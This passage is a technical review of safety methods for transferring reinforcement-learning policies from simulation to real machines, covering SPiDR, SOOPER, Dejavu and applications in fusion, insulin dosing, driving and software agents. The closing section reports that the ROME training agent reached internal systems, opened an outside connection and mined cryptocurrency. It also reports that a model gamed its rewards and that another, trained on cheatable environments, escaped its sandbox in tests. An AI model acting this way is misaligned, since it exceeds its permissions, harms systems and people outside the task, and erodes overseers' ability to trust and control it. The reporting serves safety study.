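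The main theorem assumes a penalty of γL/(1 − γ) times the largest W of any variant, applied at every state and action. The penalised cost in simulation is then at least as high as the real cost, so any policy that keeps the penalised cost within d also keeps the real cost within d. The theorem requires W and L to be finite, and some policy must be able to meet the limit with the penalty included. L can be very large at a cliff edge. At v = 3, the cart can stop safely from x = 6 but is certain to fail from x = 7. On a continuous track, the same change could happen within a millimetre.

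Nobody can calculate this penalty in advance, because L and W depend on the real system. SPiDR uses the disagreement w instead, and a second theorem gives conditions under which this works. With high probability:

W ≤ C₁w + C₂ε + terms that shrink as the number of variants grows

Here ε limits how far the real dynamics, and those of each variant, can lie from the average of all the variants. The theorem also assumes that the states stay within a bounded region and that the variants' predictions always differ by some minimum amount. If every variant has perfect brakes, they all agree about braking, so w is zero and this last assumption fails. Even when it holds, adding variants doesn't shrink the term C₂ε. The developer has to choose a λ large enough to cover an unmeasured error.

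### Trials on a race car and a walking robot

As and colleagues first tested SPiDR by training policies in one simulator and running them in another. On all six tasks, ordinary domain randomization exceeded the cost limit and SPiDR met it. For the race car, the training simulator used a simplified model of steering, while the test simulator included tyre forces and a detailed motor. SPiDR was the only method that stayed within the limit on this task. On the three tasks where the team tried different numbers of variants, eight were enough to meet the limit, and using up to 32 added little training time.

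They then tested policies on real machines. A remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, with five trials per policy. A Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, had to follow speed commands, with ten trials per policy. The Go1 incurred a cost of 1 on each step in which a joint went beyond 75% of its limit, because extreme joint movements can make the legs collide, which can cause a fall or damage the hardware.

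SPiDR met the cost limit on both machines. Domain randomization met it in simulation but greatly exceeded it on both machines. On the car, domain randomization also earned less reward, because its faster policies often overshot the goal. On the Go1, the two methods performed the task about equally well. A third method, RAMU, which is designed to withstand errors in the dynamics, followed the commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. But RAMU had trained on a single version of the simulator, and the researchers suggest that it might do better with domain randomization.

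SPiDR's policies never made the robot fall. However, ten trials without a fall show, with 95% confidence, only that a given policy falls at most about 26% of the time. The safety limit also applies only to expected cost, so a policy may still strain a joint occasionally.

The choice of λ is the weakest part of the safety claim. As and colleagues recommend starting on the real machine with a high λ, which should make the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost. They then lower λ until the measured cost approaches the limit. The first trial is safe only if the initial λ is high enough, and later trials use real data to recover performance. In a simulated comparison, Tangri and Calliess tuned SPiDR's penalty separately for each environment. SPiDR stayed safe but earned less reward than their method, which tests each policy before deployment.

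A simpler alternative is to train with a stricter cost limit. On the real race car, this reduced the cost but didn't bring it within the limit, even with a training limit of zero. The learning algorithm failed to find a policy with zero cost. A stricter limit also applies the same safety margin everywhere, whereas SPiDR's penalty is highest where the simulators disagree most. In a simulated task of swinging a pole upright on a cart, the simulators disagreed most near the upright position, where a small push can tip the pole either way.

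### Training against disturbances

Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, change the agent's actions during training instead of the simulator's physics. They first train an agent called the guide to move around in a simulator while keeping its cost within a limit. The guide has no task yet, but it receives a bonus for covering distance, since otherwise it could stay safe by doing nothing. In two versions of the method, part of each action comes from a disturbance:

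action = (1 − α) × guide's choice + α × disturbance

The disturbance is either random noise or chosen by an adversary trained to increase the cost. A third version rewards the guide for behaving less predictably. An adversary that can turn braking into coasting has the same effect as a brake failure, so the guide has to learn to slow down earlier. Other simulator errors are harder to imitate. For example, changing a robot arm's actions would not teach it about a barrier missing from the simulator.

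In the new environment, a second agent, the student, learns the actual task. The student acts until it incurs the first cost of an episode, and then the guide takes over. This can keep the total cost low when harm builds up gradually, but it can't save a cart whose first cost comes from the drop. To prevent that, the designer would have to assign a cost to entering a warning zone where the guide could still stop the cart.

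A theorem shows that, for some distance δ, a guide that is safe under all dynamics within δ of the simulator's is also safe under any dynamics the real environment might have. The theorem assumes that these possible dynamics differ by a bounded amount, that both environments offer the same actions, and that the guide's view of the new environment keeps all the information relevant to safety. It doesn't give the size of δ, and researchers can calculate the α needed for a given δ only in special cases. If δ is large, there may be no safe policy, or the only safe policy may be to do nothing, which would be of little use to the student.

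Zubia and colleagues therefore tested several values of α. Guides trained with disturbances tended to have lower costs in the worst environments without doing worse overall. In difficult environments, some of them enabled completely safe transfers, while guides trained without disturbances did not.

### Can better simulators replace real exploration?

Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, predicts that robots will improve mainly through reinforcement learning in conventional simulators, starting from real data and ending with deployment in the real world. Results so far give this view some support. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* points out that transfers from simulation that used to be impossible now succeed regularly, and mentions NVIDIA's Doorman project, which taught a robot to open a door, though with many difficulties. SCORE more than doubled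 its robots' average success rate without any real-world practice beyond the original demonstrations.

Sergey Levine of the robotics company Physical Intelligence puts more weight on real experience. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that once robots are competent enough to be useful, they can improve by collecting experience in the world. An episode of the podcast Automated presents a similar view, that progress depends on gathering the right real-world data and on systems that improve through deployment. These arguments are mainly about competence. They don't show that robots must take risks, because a robot that always follows a cautious policy also gathers experience.

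Safety also requires developers to compare simulators with the real system, because comparing simulators with one another can't reveal an error they all share. Yang and colleagues are right that a high-fidelity simulator removes the need for safe exploration, but a developer can establish its fidelity only by measuring the real machine. As and colleagues suggest combining policies trained in simulation with safe exploration after deployment.

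Some of these measurements carry little risk. The cart can survive eight brake failures in a row at x = 1 with v = 1, so a developer can test the brakes there many times if someone carries the cart back after each run.

However, brakes that are reliable at v = 1 may fail at v = 3, just as the race car model with too little tyre grip was accurate only in gentle driving. A simulator can help choose which speeds and positions to test, and a better one can reduce the number of tests. But as long as a machine behaves differently near its limits, and failure there does serious harm, some exploration on the real machine will remain necessary. It can proceed in cautious steps. For example, the cart can test its brakes at v = 3 while x is at most 3, where it has room to stop even if they fail once.

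## Learning and certifying policies in the real environment

After deploying a policy on a real machine, its developer can keep improving it in two main ways. The developer can let the policy keep learning on the machine, with a cautious fallback policy ready to take over, as in SOOPER, by Wendl and colleagues. Or the developer can keep training in the simulator and use data from a policy already in service to test each new policy before it acts, as in Dejavu, by Tangri and Calliess.

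### Learning with a fallback policy

SOOPER needs a fallback policy and a bound on the simulator's error. For each state and action, the bound gives the largest possible distance between the predicted next state and the real one. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) derives statistical bounds of this kind. The fallback policy must keep its expected cost within the limit d under all dynamics the bound allows.

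During an episode, SOOPER decides at each step which policy is in control:

1. The learner proposes an action.
2. SOOPER estimates Q, the cost of taking this action and then following the fallback policy for the rest of the episode.
3. It adds Q to the cost incurred so far. If the total is below d, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over and stays in control until the episode ends.

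With discounting, the learner's action goes ahead if:

c₀ + γc₁ + … + γ^(t−1) cₜ₋₁ + γ^t Q(sₜ, aₜ) < d

The estimate Q comes from a model that the agent learns from real data. SOOPER makes this estimate pessimistic by adding a penalty λσ to the cost of every predicted step, where σ is the model's uncertainty about the next state.

Suppose the limit is 5, the car has incurred a cost of 2, and discounting is negligible. The model predicts a further cost of 1.5 for the proposed action and the fallback policy together, and the check adds a margin of 1 for uncertainty. The total is 4.5, so the action goes ahead. If the total for the next proposal is 5.2, the fallback policy takes over. It can stay within the limit because the previous check included its cost.

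This rule permits some risk, unlike a shield that keeps the agent in the safe set. Suppose each attempt to brake the cart fails with probability 0.01. From x = 6 at v = 3, where one failure is fatal, full braking has an expected cost of about 0.03. SOOPER could let the learner drive into that state if the limit were 0.1, but not if it were 0.02.

### Planning around the switch

Between real episodes, the learner practises in its model. SOOPER ends a simulated episode wherever the switch to the fallback policy would happen, because a learner that ignored the switch would keep choosing routes that the fallback policy then cut short. When the simulated episode ends this way, the learner receives a cautious estimate of the reward that the fallback policy would still earn. If that estimate is 10 and a route that avoids the switch would earn 15, the learner has a reason to find that route. If no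 such route exists, it loses nothing by letting the fallback policy take over.

The learner also receives a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. Data from those states reduce the penalty in Q, so more actions pass the check in later episodes. ActSafe explores first and pursues reward afterwards, whereas SOOPER does both from the start.

When Wendl and colleagues removed early termination from the practice episodes, costs stayed high in two simulated tasks, swinging up a pole and driving a race car. With early termination, the agent used its fallback policy less as training went on.

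### What the theorems assume

The first theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within d in every one of N learning episodes. It rests on these assumptions:

- The real dynamics are a fixed function plus independent Gaussian noise.
- The dynamics, reward and cost change at limited rates, and the designer knows the limits.
- The dynamics belong to a known class of smooth functions, with a known bound on their complexity.
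- The model's error bars always contain the real dynamics.
- The fallback policy meets the cost limit under every plausible model.

The second theorem makes the same assumptions and concerns regret, the reward lost compared with the best safe policy. It also requires that policy's expected cost to be strictly below d. Over N episodes:

total regret ≤ constant × Γ^(7/2) × √N

Γ measures how much the data could reveal about the dynamics. If Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7), the average regret per episode approaches zero. The theorem therefore bounds how badly the agent performs while learning, whereas ActSafe's theorem covers only the final policy's reward.

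The first theorem also sets the penalty λ, which is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the noise. For a machine with six state variables, γ = 0.99 and a noise level of 0.01, λ is about 34,000 if the remaining constants equal 1. Even a model uncertainty of 0.0001 would add 3.4 to the cost of each step. As the noise approaches zero, the penalty grows without limit, so the theorem is of little use for nearly deterministic machines.

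In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues used the disagreement among several neural networks as σ and varied λ by hand. The experiments therefore test the algorithm's design, but the theorem does not strictly cover them. Higher values of λ made the agent meet the limit more reliably but earn less reward.

### SOOPER on a race car

The main hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands a second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them, despite delays in its controls and in the cameras that tracked it. The fallback policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics. In five training runs with different random seeds, SOOPER ended with about twice the fallback policy's reward, and the average cost stayed within the limit throughout learning.

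The car could meet this limit without avoiding every collision. The cost of touching a tyre was the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle bump had a much lower cost than a crash at full speed. Leaving the arena incurred a cost of 1 per step. This scale is reasonable for a toy car, but it would suit few machines that drive near people.

In another experiment, the team trained the fallback policy on 25,000 steps recorded from the real car, about ten minutes of driving. A policy trained in the simulator drove the car during the recording, so the fallback policy still depended indirectly on the simulator. SOOPER again improved on the fallback policy while staying within the limit.

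The team also ran five simulated tasks in which the dynamics changed between pretraining and learning. SOOPER met the limit on all five, and no other method that did so achieved clearly higher reward. It also stayed safe when random disturbances shifted each action by up to a quarter of its maximum size, although that noise does not fit the theorem's assumptions.

A fallback policy can also guide the learner's search for reward. Halving the goal's radius in a navigation task made the goal harder to find, and learners that started from scratch failed to master the task in 200 episodes. A learner that started from the pretrained policy and used a hand-written braking rule as its fallback kept the robot safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER.

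### Testing a policy on another policy's data

Dejavu tests each candidate policy before it acts in the real system. A baseline policy already known to be safe runs the system while the candidate trains in a simulator. The test then reweights the baseline's real trajectories to estimate the cost the candidate would have incurred.

Suppose that at a certain point the baseline coasts with probability 0.2 and the candidate with probability 0.4, and that both brake otherwise. Trajectories in which the baseline coasted get a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2, because the candidate would produce them twice as often. Those in which it braked get a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. If a tenth of the coasting trajectories incur a cost of 1 and the braking trajectories incur none, the baseline's average cost is 0.02 and the reweighted average is 0.04, which is the candidate's own average cost.

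Over several steps, the weights multiply:

wₜ = product of candidate's probability / baseline's probability, over steps 0 to t

estimated cost = average of ( w₀c₀ + γw₁c₁ + γ²w₂c₂ + … )

The real system's transition probabilities cancel out of these weights because both policies act in the same system, so the test doesn't need a model of it. But the baseline must choose its actions at random, with some chance of taking every action the candidate might take, because data from a baseline that never coasts, for example, contain no evidence about the effects of coasting.

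A product of many ratios can also become very large. If a trajectory's ratio is 1.1 at each of 50 steps, its weight is 117, and a few such trajectories dominate the average. Tangri and Calliess penalise candidate policies for departing from the baseline and cap the weights at about 2.7. The guarantee assumes that no weight reaches the cap.

The cap can make an unsafe policy look safe when this assumption fails. Suppose the baseline speeds up with probability 0.1, the candidate does so with probability 0.9, and a fifth of the carts that speed up go over the edge. The candidate's true expected cost is 0.18. Its weight for speeding up should be 9, but with the cap the estimate is only 0.054, so with enough data the candidate would pass a limit of 0.1. The problem is visible in the average weight, which should be 1 but is 0.37 here.

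### Checking the bound as often as needed

An estimate alone isn't enough, because the candidate may look safe by luck. An ordinary statistical test with a 5% error rate is valid for one look at a fixed amount of data. A developer who tests after every batch and stops at the first favourable result has many chances to be fooled.

Dejavu avoids this with a calculation that works like a series of bets. It first rescales the reweighted costs to lie between 0 and 1. An imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets, before each trajectory, that its cost Y will be lower than the limit m:

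new capital = old capital × (1 + b(m − Y))

The gambler chooses the stake b before seeing Y. If the true average is m or more, the bets are fair at best, so the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The developer can therefore check the capital after every trajectory and deploy the candidate as soon as it reaches 1/α. For example, with α = 0.05, m = 0.5 and b = 1, each trajectory with Y = 0.1 multiplies the capital by 1.4, so the capital passes 20 after nine such trajectories.

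### One error allowance for all future tests

A system that keeps improving needs many tests. If each test has a 7.5% chance of passing an unsafe policy, these chances add up to more than 100% after 14 tests. Dejavu instead divides a total allowance α among the tests in shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on, which sum to 1. However many tests follow, the chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy then stays within α plus a separate allowance for the initial policy being unsafe.

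Later shares are small, so later tests would need more data. Dejavu reduces this problem by passing each successful test's share on to later tests. If the policy that passed was safe, its test made no error and its share is still available. If the policy was unsafe, the guarantee has already failed, and further errors do not count. After a long run of successes, each test can use about 65% of α.

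When a candidate policy does not pass a test, the developer can test the next one on the same real trajectories, but only if neither those trajectories nor the test results are used to train or choose candidates until one has replaced the baseline. The developer therefore can't use this data to correct the simulator right after a failed test, when they would most want to.

### What a poor simulator costs

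In Dejavu, the simulator only determines which candidates are tested. If the simulator is wrong, more candidates are unsafe or barely safe, and the test rejects them or needs more data to approve them. But the probability of approving an unsafe candidate stays within the allowed limit.

The amount of data the test needs depends on the slack, which is the cost limit minus the candidate's real expected cost. Suppose the limit is 5 and a candidate's expected cost is 3 in the simulator. If the simulator is accurate, the slack is 2. If the real cost is 4, the slack is 1, and the test needs two to four times as much data, depending on how much the reweighted costs vary. If the real cost is 6, the candidate exceeds the limit, and collecting more data won't make it safe.

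Tangri and Calliess prove a lower bound on the average number of trajectories:

average number ≥ 2 ln(1/α) × (largest possible reweighted cost − limit) / slack

In the running-robot task, the limit is 5 and the reweighted cost of a trajectory can reach about 272. At the first test's allowance of 0.01875, a candidate with a slack of 1 needs at least 2,100 trajectories on average, and one with a slack of 2 needs about 1,060. Each test could collect at most 1,024 new trajectories, so it would probably not certify a safe candidate with a true cost of 4.

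The test also does not account for reward, so a candidate that earns more reward in the simulator but less in reality can replace a better baseline if its cost is low enough.

### Dejavu against three alternatives

Tangri and Calliess compared methods on three tasks, with 20 random seeds each. The "real" environment was also a simulation, and they deliberately made the training simulator too optimistic:

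| Task | What incurs a cost of 1 per step | Limit | How the "real" environment differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot | Speed above 3.21 m/s | 5 | Stronger motors, less damping |
| Navigation | Entering a hazard | 8 | Stronger motors, less damping, delayed actions |
| Icy lake | Stepping on ice | 1.4 | Moves succeed 30–40% of the time, not 50% |

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which trained directly in the "real" environment, earned the most reward but often deployed policies that exceeded the limit. This is consistent with its theory, which bounds how far each update can exceed the limit but does not rule out violations.

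High-confidence policy improvement (HCPI), which Philip Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2015, also tests each candidate on an earlier policy's data. In this comparison, its policies stayed safe but hardly improved. HCPI used a fifth of its real data to create candidates and the rest to test them. Each test used a fixed amount of data and had its own error allowance of 7.5%, so HCPI gave no useful guarantee over the 30 rounds of the longer experiments.

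Dejavu stayed within its total allowance of 10% on all three tasks and earned more reward than HCPI and SPiDR. SPiDR also stayed safe and officially used no real data, but that figure excludes the trials the researchers used to tune its penalty.

Dejavu was safe but needed a lot of data. On the running task it used an average of 9.57 million real steps, which would take about 44 hours at the race car's 60 steps a second. The average weight there was 0.80 instead of 1, so the cap affected the results. If the average weight were 0.80 at every step, the estimated cost could be too low by as much as 20, four times the limit. Separate measurements of the deployed policies suggest that the actual error was much smaller. But even 20 runs without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below 14%.

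### A laboratory between simulator and reality

The earlier *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren et al., 2022) adds a stage between the simulator and the real world, inspired by engineers' practice of testing machines on test tracks and in mock warehouses. Two policies are first trained in varied simulated rooms, one to reach a goal and one to avoid obstacles. In the "lab", a more realistic set of rooms, the robot adapts further while a shield switches control to the obstacle-avoiding policy whenever the goal-reaching policy proposes an action that seems to lead to a collision.

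The shield predicts how close the robot will come to an obstacle, so it can learn from near misses as well as collisions. Hsu and colleagues report 4% to 77% fewer safety violations than with earlier methods, depending on the setting.

The robot picks one of many related policies at random for each run. The lab results then give a guarantee about new rooms from the same distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ:

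expected score ≥ average lab score − √( (K + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N )

N is the number of lab rooms, and K measures how much lab training changed the probability of choosing each policy. Each run scores between 0 and 1 on its task, and any collision makes the score 0. With δ = 0.01 and K = 0, the guarantee is 0.20 below the lab average for 100 rooms and 0.07 below it for 1,000. Building that many physical rooms would be expensive, and the lab in this study was itself a simulation. The guarantee does not cover differences between the simulated lab and real rooms.

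The guaranteed scores were between 70% and 90%. Hsu and colleagues also tested a four-legged robot in ten real indoor spaces, with three runs in each. These tests are useful evidence of transfer, but a 90% guarantee still allows a collision in one run in ten.

A policy can also adapt to the real system without further training. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) trains a policy on many simulator variants and lets it infer from recent experience what kind of environment it is in. The policy acts cautiously at first and takes more risk as this estimate improves. The paper guarantees only that expected cost will not exceed the limit by more than an amount that depends on the estimation error, so the guarantee is weakest when the policy is first deployed.

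### Comparing the guarantees

| Method | What the guarantee limits | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| SOOPER | Expected cost of an episode | All N episodes of learning |
| Dejavu | Expected cost of a deployed policy | Every policy ever deployed |
| HCPI | Expected cost of a deployed policy | One test |
| CPO | How far a policy can exceed the cost limit | One update |
| Sim-to-Lab-to-Real | Loss of score from collisions and failed tasks, on average over new rooms | One set of policies |

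None of these methods guarantees that every trajectory is safe, and harm can still add up over many episodes. Dejavu's "lifetime" guarantee covers any number of policy changes, but it does not limit the total number of accidents.

SOOPER is the better choice when someone can bound the simulator's error and the simulator leaves out something the agent needs to learn. Dejavu suits a system that already has a safe, somewhat random policy and produces plenty of data, especially if nobody knows how good the simulator is.

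### Resets, wear and rare disasters

SOOPER and Dejavu both assume that the system returns to a fresh starting state after each episode. A cart that someone carries back to x = 0 meets this condition, but a system that runs continuously does not. Splitting its records into segments does not give independent samples, because each segment affects the next. For example, if one segment ends with hot brakes, the next starts with a higher risk. Both papers list operation without resets as an open problem.

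Their guarantees also require the real dynamics to stay the same. If brakes wear out, trajectories recorded with new brakes make a fast policy look safer than it now is. In SOOPER's theory, the agent permanently rules out any model that conflicts with earlier data, so it might exclude the correct model of the worn brakes. An operator can watch for rising costs and return to a slower policy, but this works only if wear causes small costs before it causes an accident.

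Rare disasters are the hardest case for Dejavu because the baseline's trajectories may not contain any. If they don't, no reweighting of those trajectories can reveal the danger. If the designer knows which actions are fatal, a shield can block them for both the baseline and the candidate. The shield then acts as part of the environment, so the reweighting stays valid, and the test only has to measure harm that is common enough to appear in the data.

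## Four applications compared: fusion plasma, insulin, driving and software agents

A developer can rely on these methods only as far as they know the dangers and have a simulator that reproduces them accurately and repeatably. Fusion plasma, insulin dosing, driving and software agents differ widely in both respects.

### Fusion plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas hot enough for atomic nuclei to fuse. Its control system adjusts the voltages of magnetic coils to keep the plasma's position, shape and electric current on target. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to do this for TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. Each network commands all 19 coils 10,000 times a second.

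A tall, narrow plasma holds heat better than a round one, but it tends to drift up or down, and the further it drifts the faster it moves. In one of the tallest shapes the team tried, this instability grew at a rate of about 1,400 per second. Without correction, a 1-millimetre displacement would grow to 10 centimetres in 3.3 milliseconds, too fast for a person to intervene.

Engineers know the main risks in advance and have limits for the coil current and the edge safety factor, which describes how the magnetic field lines wind around the edge of the plasma. A low value makes violent instabilities more likely. In training, a simulated run ended with a penalty whenever the policy broke a limit. The team used the same method to keep the policy away from conditions where they knew the simulator was inaccurate. SPiDR compares simulators to look for such conditions, whereas here the engineers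 identified them from experience. Unlike a shield, a penalty in training can't block a bad command on the real machine.

The simulator solves physical equations for the coils, the surrounding metal and the plasma. The randomness comes from the noise and variation that the designers add, so in principle a fixed seed makes a run repeatable. They modelled delays, measurement noise and voltage offsets, and used domain randomization to vary the plasma's pressure, electrical resistance and current distribution.

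The policies then ran on TCV without further training. A conventional controller created each plasma, then handed control to the network. In the first test, the network raised the plasma current from 110 to 150 kiloamperes, changed the plasma's shape and height, and lowered the current again for shutdown. The researchers wanted errors below 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimetres, and the typical (root-mean-square) errors were 0.62 kiloamperes and 0.75 centimetres. In more extreme shapes, the errors in current and overall shape reached 3.5 kiloamperes and 1.6 centimetres. These figures come from successful demonstrations, so they don't measure how often the controller would lose a plasma.

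Other teams have since used reinforcement learning on other machines. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) reports stable control on a real machine, with the policy taking over in more than ten discharges (single runs of the plasma). Its simulator reconstructs earlier discharges. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) points out that the range of training conditions determines where a controller works reliably. Outside that range, it can still operate, but less precisely.

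Sensors can cause a sim-to-real gap too. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026), a policy controlled how fast different layers of the plasma rotate. On the real tokamak, the rotation followed its targets, but with steady errors. The policy also commanded the actuators much more or less strongly than it had in simulation, mainly because its simulated inputs came from a careful analysis done after each discharge, while the real controller had to use fast estimates. *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control* (2026) tries to close this gap with a converter that turns the post-discharge data into imitations of the fast estimates, so that the policy can train on realistic inputs.

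A sudden loss of the plasma is routine in a small research tokamak but could damage one the size of ITER, the international reactor under construction in France. This makes a control policy harder to test on the larger machine, because its operators can't rely on learning from many failures. *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a policy for a machine of that size but tests it only in simulation. The paper suggests using the simulator to see how close each actuator comes to its limit, which could help operators choose which conditions to try first.

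### Insulin dosing

Insulin dosing has an unusually detailed risk profile. Doctors have target ranges for blood glucose, and functions such as Kovatchev's turn each reading into a risk score.

The universities of Virginia and Padova developed the standard simulator, UVA/Padova. It uses equations to predict how meals and insulin change the glucose of virtual patients, each with different parameters. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration accepted it as a substitute for animal trials of some insulin control algorithms. Developers could then go straight from simulation to human trials, which were still required.

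Insulin simulations are easy to repeat because a seed can fix the random meals and sensor errors. How well the simulator matches a particular person is less certain. Exercise, illness and stress change how much insulin the body needs. If a simulator leaves out exercise, a dose that looks safe in it may be too high on the day of a long run.

Reinforcement learning has produced impressive results on virtual patients. *Toward adaptive therapeutic timing*, a review, lists a controller for type 1 diabetes tested on 30 virtual patients. Compared with conventional methods, it cut the median risk score from 8.34 to 4.24 and the total time with low glucose from 4,610 days to 6. The 4,610 days amount to about 154 per patient, which no trial in people could allow. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, a 2026 review, describes controllers that also cope with meals the patient hasn't announced,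 including one tested on virtual patients.

Zhao, Chaw and colleagues (2025) write in *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning* that problems with safety and training efficiency have held back clinical use. Their controller combines guidance in advance with correction afterwards.

There is much less evidence from people. *Artificial intelligence in glycemic management for diabetes* describes a method for type 2 diabetes that learned doses by practising on a model of patients. In a 2023 trial, Wang, Liu and colleagues used a method of this kind to treat 16 patients in hospital. Their average glucose fell from about 200 to 155 mg/dL, and none had severe hypoglycaemia. But with so few patients, the risk of a severe episode could still be as high as about 17% per patient (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Because the trial compared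 patients before and after treatment, it also can't separate the algorithm's effect from that of being in hospital.

In another small trial, each participant used both a neural network and a conventional controller. According to *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, glucose was in the target range 86.1% of the time with the network and 87.5% with the conventional controller. It was below 70 mg/dL for 1.9% and 1.8% of the time respectively, or about 27 and 26 minutes a day. The network needed a sixth as much computation. However, its developers had designed it to reproduce a conventional controller, so the trial provides little evidence about learning by trial and error.

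An algorithm can also learn from medical records without a simulator. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* describes one trained on the records of 5,228 patients. The researchers estimated how much reward its doses would have earned, with higher scores meaning better control:

| Test data | Algorithm | Clinicians | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
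| 920 patients, internal test | 0.00 | −1.29 | 1.29 |
| 649 patients, external test | −0.63 | −1.02 | 0.39 |

The algorithm did better in both tests, but its advantage shrank by 70% on the external data. This resembles a sim-to-real gap, except that the algorithm moved from one set of records to another. Records also contain little evidence about doses that clinicians rarely gave. Dejavu has the same difficulty with actions its baseline rarely takes.

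### Driving

Collisions and departures from the road are easy to define, so a driving simulator can detect both automatically. Other people's behavior is the difficult part of the risk profile.

In self-play, an agent trains alongside copies of itself, so the traffic becomes more skilful as the agent improves. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple used this method in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). Their simulator, Gigaflow, generated 1.6 billion kilometres of driving, and the policy learned without any examples of human driving. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) cites the 2025 paper's main safety result, more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents (collisions or departures from the road).

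The learned policy also drove the other cars in that evaluation. If every copy learned to merge into half-metre gaps because it could rely on the others to hold their speed, the simulator might record no collisions, but a human who braked in surprise could cause one. *SPACeR* (2025) calls this divergence from human behaviour one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. It rewards the agent for driving as a model of human drivers would. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did test their policy on recorded real-world scenes with human drivers, where it outperformed earlier methods, but the recorded drivers couldn't react to the car it controlled.

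*TerraZero* (2026) notes other simplifications in Gigaflow, which uses only synthetic maps and gives all vehicles the same kind of dynamics. Most self-play policies receive a list of object positions instead of camera images, so their scores do not include mistakes in recognising a pedestrian. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a trade-off between a simulator's speed and the detail of its scenes, and proposes training policies directly on simulated images as a compromise. More detail does not guarantee repeatability, as the variation between CARLA's repeated runs showed.

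*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* describes an attempt to reproduce Gigaflow's approach with a different simulator, as a step towards driving in the Estonian city of Tartu. The resulting policies did not reach Gigaflow's performance. The training process differed substantially from Gigaflow's, so this doesn't refute the original result, but it does show that the result is hard to transfer to another system.

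In 2025, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, analysed 56.7 million miles driven on real roads without a human at the wheel. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than the researchers estimated for human drivers in the same areas. This result applies to Waymo's whole system, including its sensors and maps, on the roads where it operates. It does not validate a policy trained in Gigaflow, and Gigaflow's 3 million kilometres can't be used to predict injuries on real roads.

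Road tests must cover very long distances to detect rare harm. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the example of a car that drives a million miles without its test driver intervening, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. As with simulated runs, though, 95% confidence in that bound takes about three million miles without a failure. In the US, about 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven, so showing with the same confidence that a car is at least that safe would take about 250 million miles without a death. Dalrymple and colleagues add that even a good record may not last, because people might drive more aggressively around autonomous cars after getting used to them.

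### Software agents in training

A software agent is a language model that can run commands, edit files and use websites. Developers often train one by giving it a task, such as repairing a program, and rewarding it if the repaired program passes a set of tests. The agent works in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from other systems.

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes how a team at Alibaba trained an agent called ROME on programming tasks. Each task came with a fixed set of software, fixed commands for building and testing the program, and automatic tests. The sandbox system can save and restore environments and restrict each one's network access. ROME solved 57.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test based on faults in real software.

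Unlike a driving simulator, a sandbox runs real programs. A command that deletes a file in the sandbox would delete it on any similar computer, so fidelity is high for tasks that involve only the sandbox. The developer can also replace a damaged sandbox with a fresh copy. However, the sandbox does not model the rest of the world, and if its isolation fails, the agent can affect real people and systems.

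The risk profile for software agents is also much less complete. The cart has one drop and a tokamak has a list of operating limits, but nobody can list every harmful thing an agent might do with a computer. Whether a command is harmful can depend on who owns the target computer and what they have allowed.

ROME's developers discovered this when Alibaba's firewall reported security violations coming from their training servers. At first they suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred over several runs and coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The agent had tried to reach internal systems, opened a remote-access connection to an outside computer, and used the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency. None of this was in the task instructions or needed to complete the tasks.

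The paper attributes these actions to reinforcement learning and calls them "instrumental side effects" of using tools. The logs are good evidence that the agent took the actions but weaker evidence of why, because they don't show that mining or opening the connection increased its reward. The agent might have tried them for some other reason. The developers learned of the danger from a firewall rather than from anything they were measuring in training. They then created training tasks with hidden security hazards, along with examples of safe ways to complete them.

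Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a different problem: training environments that reward cheating. In February 2026, the company found that a model in training was gaming its rewards, for example by adding notes to an imagined reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy of the model. A developer can therefore restore the agent as well as its sandbox, though neither step undoes harm outside the sandbox.

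In April, Anthropic stopped changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for faults, including rewards that a model could earn by cheating and tasks that didn't work. To study the effect of such faults, its researchers trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. They then tested it with another language model simulating the result of every command, so no real system was harmed. In these tests, the trained model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. It had not behaved as badly before this training, and neither did several of the company's public models. The experiment shows that faulty rewards can make a model dangerous in other situations. But all the environments used were faulty, so it does not show how much damage a smaller share of them would do.

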